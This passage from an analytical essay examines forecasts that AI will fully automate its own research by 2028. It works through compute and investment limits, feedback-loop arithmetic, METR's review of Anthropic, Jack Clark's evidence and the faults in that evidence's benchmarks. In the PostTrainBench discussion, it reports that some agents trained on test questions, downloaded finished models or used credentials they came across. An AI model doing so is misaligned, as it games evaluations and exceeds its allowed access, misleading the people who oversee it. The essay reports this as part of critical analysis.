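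Money could also run short well before power or chips do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most of the companies' spending is funded by investors who expect future returns, rather than by current revenue. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Investors may be right to expect more, but if they change their minds, compute growth could fall within a year or two.

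Epoch AI's projection assumed that AI companies' revenue would grow threefold a year, but Todd finds a rate of eightfold a year for 2026 so far. However, part of the acceleration comes from adding up companies that grow at different speeds. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 3 and grows threefold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 4 to 19 to 127. The total's growth rises from 4.8 times to 6.7 times, although neither company has sped up. The total can keep accelerating only if Anthropic keeps growing about tenfold a year as it gets bigger, and Todd considers this the crucial question.

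Physical limits seem unlikely to stop the trend before 2029, but a fall in investment could. After 2030, cost becomes a much stronger reason to expect slower growth. A forecast for 2035 should therefore give more weight to a possible slowdown than a forecast for 2028, even if both extend the same trend line.

### Pauses and other decisions

Some drivers depend on what a few people decide. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training its latest models. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's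 chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

A short pause has little effect on a long forecast. If all progress stops for two weeks, every later point on the line moves back by two weeks, which is about a ninth of a doubling if the doubling time is 131 days. An agreement that halved the pace for two years would move later points back by a year. So far there is little sign of such a slowdown. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was examining Anthropic's data when Amodei made his appeal, and found that the company's progress was speeding up.

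A curve fitted to past data can't predict a decision like this. The forecaster can either make the forecast conditional ("if nobody slows development on purpose") or estimate the chance of a long slowdown separately. Clark's 60% has no such condition, so it must include the chance that companies or governments hold development back.

### When AI speeds up its own development

AI could push the trend the other way by speeding up AI research. People often call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but the term has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as compute and the number of researchers, stopped growing.

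Their answer depends on how much of a gain in capability comes back after one trip around the loop. With their measure of capability, the calculation is

loop strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming both triple every year, the return is 1. The last term is the 6.5 index points from before, gained each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e. The acceleration sustains itself if the loop strength is above 1, which requires each index point to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

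From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% per index point since coding agents appeared. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. An extra index point from outside the loop leads to another 0.6 points, then 0.35, then 0.2, for an eventual total of about 2.4 points, including the first. AI therefore adds a good deal to progress, but the additional gains shrink with each round. At 20% per point, the loop strength would be 1.3 and the gains would grow with each round.

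The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% exceeds it. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they think the loop has been getting stronger.

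Even a loop that is strong enough may later weaken. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 10 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55% of the original amount. Another tenfold gain reduces it only to 50.5%, and it can never fall below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt. On a chart, a spurt would look like the start of runaway growth, but it would end when the other process accounted for nearly all the compute.

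The loop could also need only a narrow set of skills. Finding better algorithms mainly requires AI systems to be good at work that a computer can check, so progress might speed up in those skills but not in the ones most other jobs require.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

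According to the METR summary that thezvi quotes, the public evidence for the doubling METR reported is Anthropic's own capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4.

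The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tailor its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public evidence isn't enough to settle this, so a forecaster who wants one figure for the whole industry should probably start closer to 1.4 than to 1.9.

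METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration, and is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, this means AI is adding 80% of the old pace and other causes are adding 20%. METR thinks those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

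Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

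Anthropic's own figures were lower at first. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks) put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times.

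Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy instead uses the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. A faster baseline gives a smaller ratio for the same recent progress. Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already passed the policy's threshold of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had passed an early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of 2.

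### Speed-ups of 2 times and 12 times

Reports on AI research at Anthropic mention speed-ups anywhere from 1.4 to 12 times. Much of the spread is there because the figures measure different things:

| What sped up | Reported factor | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores, all developers' models | 1.4 | METR's analysis |
| Index scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | METR's analysis |
| Discovery of better algorithms | 2 to 3 | Cotra's calculation |
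| Code merged per engineer per day, since 2024 | 8 | Anthropic's records |
| Researchers' effective labour | about 10 | Cotra's calculation |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | about 12 | Staff's own estimates |

Cotra shows how the smaller figures might fit with the larger ones. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. With the growth factors of 5 and 3 from the earlier example, algorithms would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a figure of 2 to 3 times as fast. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute stays the same, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries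 sooner, which brings her estimate to about 10 times as much labour.

That is close to the factor of 12 that staff report, but the match only weakly supports her model. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the staff figure comes from interviews and informal polls. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic report gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also says that the figure for code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

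The index figures are the ones that matter for a capability forecast. Multiplying the trend's slope by 12 because engineers feel 12 times as productive would treat labour as the only driver. The index figures also differ from the share of research tasks that AI leads, which can rise without progress speeding up.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. A doubling of the pace of progress through extra labour rules out the view that limited compute makes such labour nearly useless, but experiments could still become the bottleneck later.

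Clark's forecast depends only on the first conclusion, because an acceleration that starts after full automation can't make full automation arrive sooner. The acceleration METR measured could, but only if the abilities AI still lacks are improving as fast as those in the index, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

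## Combining many results by judgement: Jack Clark's 2026 forecast

Clark combines his results by judgement rather than by formula. He grants that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. To check his 60% estimate, a reader needs to set out his premises, look at the evidence for each, and work out how much each piece adds to the others.

### Five premises and a gap

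The argument runs as follows:

1. AI has largely automated coding. Besides SWE-bench scores and METR's time horizons, Clark reports that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems.
2. AI is getting good at the core skills of AI research, such as reproducing published results, fine-tuning models and rewriting the low-level code that runs on AI chips.
3. AI systems can manage other AI systems. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, one agent can direct several others.
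4. Most AI research is engineering. Researchers scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. They rarely need an idea as original as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.
5. Companies are spending heavily to reach this goal. When Clark wrote, OpenAI planned to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million.

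Clark estimates about a 30% chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2027 and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

Measurements support only the first two premises. For the third, Clark describes products but gives no success rates. The fourth is his reading of the field's history, and the fifth is about what companies intend to do. Their intentions are some evidence, since OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built its research intern on schedule.

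The premises directly support only a weaker claim than the forecast. Clark says that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it isn't yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. For an AI system to train its successor alone, either engineering has to be enough or AI has to start producing original research ideas in time. Clark thinks uncreative systems could still improve themselves, only more slowly, so he treats creativity as optional here. However, its absence is his reason for not expecting the event in 2027, and hardly any of his benchmarks measure it.

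### Five series and their faults

Time horizons aside, Clark's measurements come mainly from five tests:

| Test | First score | Latest score in the essay | What it tests | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, April 2026 | Fixing reported problems in real software | Faulty grading; problems leaked into training data; two different sets of problems |
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 | Running a paper's code to reproduce its results | Errors or shortcuts in 31 of 45 tasks; new scaffold and new grading |
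| MLE-Bench | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 | 75 past machine-learning competitions | Scaffold changed along with the model; solutions may be in training data |
| PostTrainBench | none given | 25–28%, April 2026 (human work: 51%) | Fine-tuning small language models | No trend; some agents cheated |
| Anthropic's training speed-up task | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | Making a small training program run faster | One task, run by the company itself; weak human comparison |

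The first and last SWE-bench scores seem to come from different sets of problems. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, so the 2% must come from the original collection, while the 93.9% appears to be a score on Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of Verified's 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, most often tests that required one particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions.

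A model that failed all of the faulty problems, which number about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, could score at most 84%, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It failed only about 30 problems in total, so it passed at least 50 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. Memorization is a likely explanation, because a model that has seen the original solution can reproduce a detail that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions got into the training data, as another fundamental problem with the benchmark.

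However, most of the rise is probably real. In the audit, o3 consistently solved the other 362 problems, or 72% of the set, and contamination is unlikely to explain most of the increase from 2% to 72%. OpenAI at first encouraged others to switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

CORE-Bench has the opposite problem, because its final score is sound but the trend is misleading. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the announcement that Clark cites, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold behind the first score of 21.5%. It scored 78% with Claude Code as the scaffold, and 95% after the researchers corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth. Of the 74-point rise, 20.5 points came with the scaffold unchanged, 36 from a new scaffold and 17.5 from new grading.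 Anyone who extends a line through the two published scores counts all three gains as progress in AI models. The grading faults may also have made the first score too low, though many of them only affected agents good enough to reach them.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then went through the logs of the best agents. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with 4 tasks in both groups. In one task, agents had to name the blue line in a chart and could guess the answer from the plotting software's colour order. They removed or repaired the affected tasks and added ten new ones. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version. Two of the 12 agents also got full marks on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields outside the original benchmark, such as physics and engineering, although with so few tasks the 95% interval for a perfect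 score goes down to 83%. The faults did not cause the high scores, and Clark is right that AI can now do this kind of work.

A score of 95% doesn't measure everything that matters for research without people. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the answers were correct, and no agent's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. An automated researcher that can't tell which of its results to trust would need someone to check them.

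Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized trial in which five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, using an agent in half of their attempts. Attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true ratio is probably higher, because 5 of the 25 attempts without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of those with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did everything after the setup. But the five participants had co-written the study, and they knew when they had help. They also chose papers whose code should run in under 45 minutes, and the trial could not assess whether the results were correct. The trial suggests that near-perfect benchmark scores correspond to saving at least half the time on one narrow task.

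The rise on MLE-Bench is harder to interpret because both the model and the scaffold changed between the two scores, and nobody has separated their effects. On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold raised the score by 36 points. MLE-Bench's tasks are past competitions from Kaggle, a site for predictive modelling contests, so AI models may have read about winning methods during training.

PostTrainBench comes closest to the event in Clark's forecast, since the agents have to improve other language models. The best agents scored about half as high as the human developers of the same small models. Clark gives no earlier score, so there is no trend line to extend. *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a reply to his essay, points out that some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded finished models or used login credentials they had come across. Such cheating would matter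 more in a system that trains its successor with no people involved, where it could go unnoticed and damage every later model.

Anthropic's speed-up task has the steepest curve of the five. The average speed-up went from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 16.5 in November, 30 in February 2026 and 52 in April. That is 4.2 doublings in 11 months, or one every 2.6 months. Clark compares these results with a human researcher, who would need four to eight hours for a speed-up of 4 times, but a better comparison would be what an expert achieves in a month. An average of 52 could also come from very uneven results, such as four runs at 15 times and one at 200. And the starting program leaves much more room for improvement than the code AI companies use to train their largest models, which their engineers have already worked hard to optimize. We therefore can't infer much from a 52-fold speed-up of the small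 program about how much faster an agent could make real training.

### How much eight results are worth

Clark's answer to such faults is that the aggregate matters more than any one data point. This is right if the tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose eight series each give a date for some milestone, and each date has a typical error of two years. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the average falls to about 0.7 years. But if all eight dates are too early for the same reason, their average will be too early as well.

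A standard formula covers the cases in between:

effective number of series = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of series and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Clark's essay has about eight such results: the five tests, METR's time horizon, the research on code for AI chips, and an experiment in automated alignment research. If r is 0.8, the eight carry as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent series. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred would be equivalent to only 1.25.

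The effect on a probability can be large. Imagine a reader who starts at 10% and thinks that one independent result of this kind should double the odds:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of series | Typical error of the average date | Reader's probability after eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.7 years | 97% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 years | 28% |
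| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | 20% |

The same eight results can imply near certainty or a one-in-five chance, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured. The 0.8 figure is only an example, but there are good reasons to think the correlation is high.

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly all of these tests use tasks that a program can check and companies can train for, so all eight results may overstate progress on the rest of research at the same time. Clark acknowledges that code for AI chips is unusually well suited to AI because it is easy to check. He also chose all eight results himself.

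These are correlations between errors, not between scores. Scores would rise together even if every test were perfect, because the models are getting better.

A good argument for Clark's method is that agreement between different tests rules out explanations that apply to only one of them. Memorized solutions might account for the last part of the rise on SWE-bench, but they can't easily account for success on CORE-Bench's newly written tasks. Grading errors on CORE-Bench don't affect results in Kaggle competitions. The most obvious explanation common to all eight results is that AI systems have become very good at well-specified technical work. Together, the results are strong evidence for that conclusion, but much weaker evidence about the parts of research that none of the eight tests covers.

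### Tests that improved, and tests that didn't

Someone who picks examples after seeing the scores can make almost any trend look general. Suppose there are forty tests of skills that matter for AI research, and scores on ten of them have risen quickly. An essay that cites eight of those ten would read the same whether scores on the other thirty had risen or stood still, so readers can't tell from it how common rapid improvement is.

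Clark partly makes up for this by including evidence against his own view. He reports that a team of mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, got 13 solutions, and considered one of them interesting. He also mentions Move 37, a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played ten years earlier, and considers the lack of a more impressive successor since then weak evidence against his view.

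He left out some hard coding tests. *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* cites ProgramBench, on which AI systems must build whole programs, some as large as the database SQLite. None of the models tested completed a task in full. Later results from other tests have also been low. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which measures how code quality declines in AI-assisted projects, has 196 checkpoints. By its strictest count, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 14% of them and GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, 16%. On a looser count that covers core functions, both solve about 70%.

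Critics can also select examples, though, and low scores on a new benchmark are normal. Clark expects such early results to improve dramatically within months or a year, as they did on the tests he describes. That is reasonable to expect for the next checkable test, but he bases it on tests he cites because they improved.

A better check would be to list every test of AI research skills published in 2024, including those that researchers have since stopped using, and then count how many the best systems had mastered two years later. If they had mastered nearly all of them, selection hardly matters, but if it was a third, Clark's examples are unusual.

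### Replies for and against

The sharpest published disagreement is over the gap between engineering and research. *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* puts the chance of the event by 2028 below 10%, but considers it possible by 2036. It accepts that AI already speeds up researchers and that by 2028 AI agents will probably write much of the leading companies' code and run many of their experiments. But it argues that a system training its successor on its own would also have to choose research directions, divide up scarce computing power, build trustworthy tests and interpret unclear results, and that a mistake in any of these could ruin the work that follows. It also argues that chips and power would slow each round of improvement, though this objection applies more to a runaway feedback loop than to Clark's event, which needs only one successor.

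Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, made a narrower objection. He expects models to take over the work of junior researchers but doubts that they will develop research taste (a feel for which experiments are worth running) or put together a coherent long-term agenda, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

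On the other side, some researchers report that AI can already do more than engineering. Clark cites *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents proposed ideas and ran experiments on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers, but Clark adds that the work was small in scale and that the result doesn't yet carry over to a production model. People had also already chosen the problem and defined success by giving the agents a score to improve.

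NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Clark moved his forecast to an earlier date in October, partly because of TasteVal, a benchmark of research taste from P-Zero Research, and partly because of new mathematical results that looked creative to him. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) describes how TasteVal works. Each of 20 models suggested experiments for eight problems from AI development, and the same coding agent ran them all, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best attempts of human experts with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before.

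TasteVal is better evidence on the disputed point than anything in the May essay, but it covers only part of research taste. The models didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying. The problems also gave quick results that were easy to check, a limitation the earlier tests share. The fast trend applies only to computing power. For the quality of the final result, TasteVal found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no similar acceleration, so a forecaster who quotes only the three-month figure leaves out the slower trend from the same test.

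A simple calculation shows where the two sides probably differ. Let E be the chance that AI can do all the engineering by the end of 2028, U the chance that engineering is then enough, and I the chance that original ideas arrive in time if they are needed. The chance of the event is

E × (U + (1 − U) × I)

Neither side has published such figures, but invented ones can reproduce both conclusions:

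| | E | U | I | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster near Clark | 85% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| A forecaster near the critical reply | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The critic, persuaded about engineering | 85% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| The forecaster near Clark, after better evidence on ideas | 85% | 40% | 75% | 72% |

On these numbers, fully convincing the critic about engineering would change their forecast by only six percentage points. That is a problem for Clark's essay, because most of its evidence concerns engineering. More saturated coding tests would do little to settle the disagreement, but results from a harder version of TasteVal could change either side's forecast substantially.

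### What 30% and 60% imply

Clark has stated his forecast with varying strength. The essay opens with "60%+", which is a lower limit, and closes with "~60%", which is a central estimate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that the event is "more likely than not" by the end of 2028, which could mean a probability as low as 51%. The 60% figure is the easiest to work with.

Taken together, his two probabilities also contain a forecast for 2028 alone. In 70% of the futures he considers, the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027. In 30% of them (60% minus 30%), it happens in 2028. The chance that it happens in 2028, if it hasn't happened before, is therefore

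(0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

A reader who finds 60% plausible should check whether 43% for a single year also seems plausible. Since Clark doesn't expect the event in 2026, nearly all of the first 30% falls in 2027, so the yearly chance rises from about 30% to 43%. That rise makes sense to someone who believes the trend will continue and each year brings AI closer to the goal.

His October statement is harder to turn into numbers. According to NDTV, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement is now "more likely" to become possible in 2027, where before he had thought 2028 more likely. If he means more likely than not, his probability for 2027 has risen from 30% to above 50%. If he means only that 2027 is more likely than 2028, a shift of one or two percentage points would be enough, because in May he gave the two years roughly equal probabilities. He may also be forecasting a different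 event, since "full" self-improvement could require more than training one successor.

A reader who commented on the critical reply asked how anyone would know if a model called Opus 7 could build a better Opus 8 by itself, since Anthropic is unlikely to let it try. Clark forecasts an ability that a company might have good reasons never to demonstrate, so the forecast could come true without any public evidence.

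### If it hasn't happened by 2029

Clark also thinks that if AI R&D isn't fully automated by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a "fundamental deficiency" in current methods, and people will have to invent something new. He deserves credit for committing himself in advance, but the conclusion is too strong. It implies that the yearly chance of full automation rises from 30% to 43% in 2028, then drops to almost nothing on 1 January 2029. If the chance stayed at 43% in 2029, the total by the end of that year would be 77%.

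Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that current methods are sufficient, and a 75% chance that, if they are, the event happens by the end of 2028. Multiplying the two gives Clark's 60%. The remaining 40% is split evenly between deficient methods and sufficient methods that need more time, so if the deadline passes without the event, the chance that the methods are deficient rises from 20% to 50%. Clark could conclude that they are deficient only by ruling out a delay almost completely, which is difficult for someone who was unsure between 2027 and 2028.

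Delays could have many causes besides a flaw in the methods. Investors could lose patience, or companies could pause training, as OpenAI did in 2026, or keep people involved for safety when they are no longer strictly needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote a month after his essay, is more tentative. It describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" and puts "20XX?" where the date would go.

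The trend lines would help distinguish a delay from a deficiency. If scores on tests of research taste are still improving at their usual pace in December 2028, the event is probably just late. If the scores have been flat for two years while computing power kept growing, Clark's explanation becomes much more convincing.

### A checklist for collections of evidence

Anyone can apply the same checks to other forecasts that rest on many separate results:

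1. Write down the event and everything that has to be true for it to happen. Place each piece of evidence under the claim it supports, and see which claims have little or none.
2. For each series, check whether the first and last scores come from the same tasks, scaffold and grading. If they don't, estimate how much of the rise comes from those changes.
3. Separate trends from single results. One score can show a level, but nobody can extend it.
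4. Look for audits, and note whether each fault makes the scores too high or too low.
5. List the errors that several tests could share, and recalculate the effective number of series with low, middle and high correlations.
6. Search for tests of the same skills that barely improved, including ones that researchers have stopped using.
7. Ask which new result would change the forecast most. If the collection contains nothing of that kind, adding more of the same evidence won't help much.
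8. Work out the chance that the probabilities imply for each separate year, and decide in advance what a missed deadline would mean.

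## Counting automated tasks and finding the ones that hold up the rest

Clark's evidence covers only the parts of AI research that someone has built a test for. To avoid this gap, a forecaster can list all the tasks in a job, rate how far AI has automated each one, and track the automated share over time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes this for AI research. With a full list, forecasters could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which parts nobody is measuring.

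Economists already study automation this way, mostly with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 jobs and their tasks. But its tasks are too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. The job closest to that of a researcher at a leading AI company has 15 tasks, and the first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes almost everything an AI engineer does, so nobody could say whether AI has automated it.

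### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Epoch AI's own list, published in June 2026, has over sixty tasks in six categories that correspond to parts of the research cycle. The "Run" category includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to customers. Epoch split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and tried to divide tasks that require research taste especially finely because people disagree about them.

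They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | People, without AI |
| 1, marginal | People, who occasionally use AI for lookups or brainstorming |
| 2, assists | Mostly people, with AI speeding up parts of the task |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and people make the decisions |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and people supervise and approve |
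| 5, autonomous | AI, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It hopes a better version will give forecasters a new trend to extend, but sees two difficulties. Nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before AI research speeds up dramatically, and the tasks may change. Human researchers write memos to summarize their findings, for instance, but AI systems might have other ways to share them. Future systems might also make progress by methods that don't resemble human research, which a list based on human work would miss.

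### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index that uses the same scale. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then studied how staff do the tasks and how much AI they use, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings.

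In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

The 26% figure depends on how much each task counts, which Raj's report does not explain. Suppose AI leads four of a team's ten tasks, but those four take only 15% of the team's hours. AI's share is then 40% if every task counts equally and 15% if tasks are weighted by hours. Tasks can also be weighted by importance. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, which covers many occupations, weighted each task in a job by its importance and by how often Claude succeeds at it.

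The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests, because the figure counts only tasks that have crossed from "collaborates" to "leads". Suppose that in February 1% of the work was at level 4, 89% at level 3 and 10% at level 2, and by August 25% of the work had moved from level 3 to level 4. The figure would be 26 times as high, but the average rating would have risen only from 2.91 to 3.16.

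Two points are also too few to extrapolate from. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027. If it follows a logistic curve through the same two points, it reaches about 92% by then. Neither projection applies to level 5, which Clark's event requires, because the share at that level is still zero and there is no trend to extend.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the method, including the lack of a standard method across companies and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has done. If the AI's ratings are always too high by the same amount, the trend is still informative, but a new version of the grader could make the ratings jump even if automation hasn't increased. It would help if people rated a random sample of the tasks without seeing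 Claude's ratings.

Task counts for the whole economy can differ even more. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database. It found that people used AI for at least three-quarters of an occupation's tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with 4% in an earlier study by Anthropic. Both studies count conversations, so they measure use and not success. The paper also tested one model, Kimi-k2.5, on simulated office work. The model usually followed the right overall sequence of steps but got only about 60% of the individual tool calls right.

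### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech group, measured AI success across many jobs using more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience in the relevant occupation. The ratings covered 6,648 O\*NET tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each participant read one example of a task and rated five models' answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

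Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The best models also improved quickly on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, from a 60% success rate in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The images in the title describe two ways such progress could reach workers. In a crashing wave, AI goes from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding within a short time, so workers who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI gets better at short and long tasks together, and its success rate on each rises over several years.

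The two images correspond to steep and flat curves on a chart of success rate against task length. When a task gets ten times as long, a 60% success rate falls to about 53% on the MIT curve and to about 34% on a curve with the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data. They conclude that the tide better describes most of the jobs they studied.

The MIT researchers considered several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of its curve. Badly estimated task lengths could flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. The researchers think the kind of task probably matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite answers and theirs are open-ended. How answers are judged may matter too. A program that runs code will find a fault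 that someone reading an answer of at most 700 words could miss, and if readers miss more faults in long tasks, the MIT curve is flatter than it should be.

The flat curve also produces a misleading doubling time. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's 3.6 months. But this comes from a rise of only about ten percentage points in 15 months:

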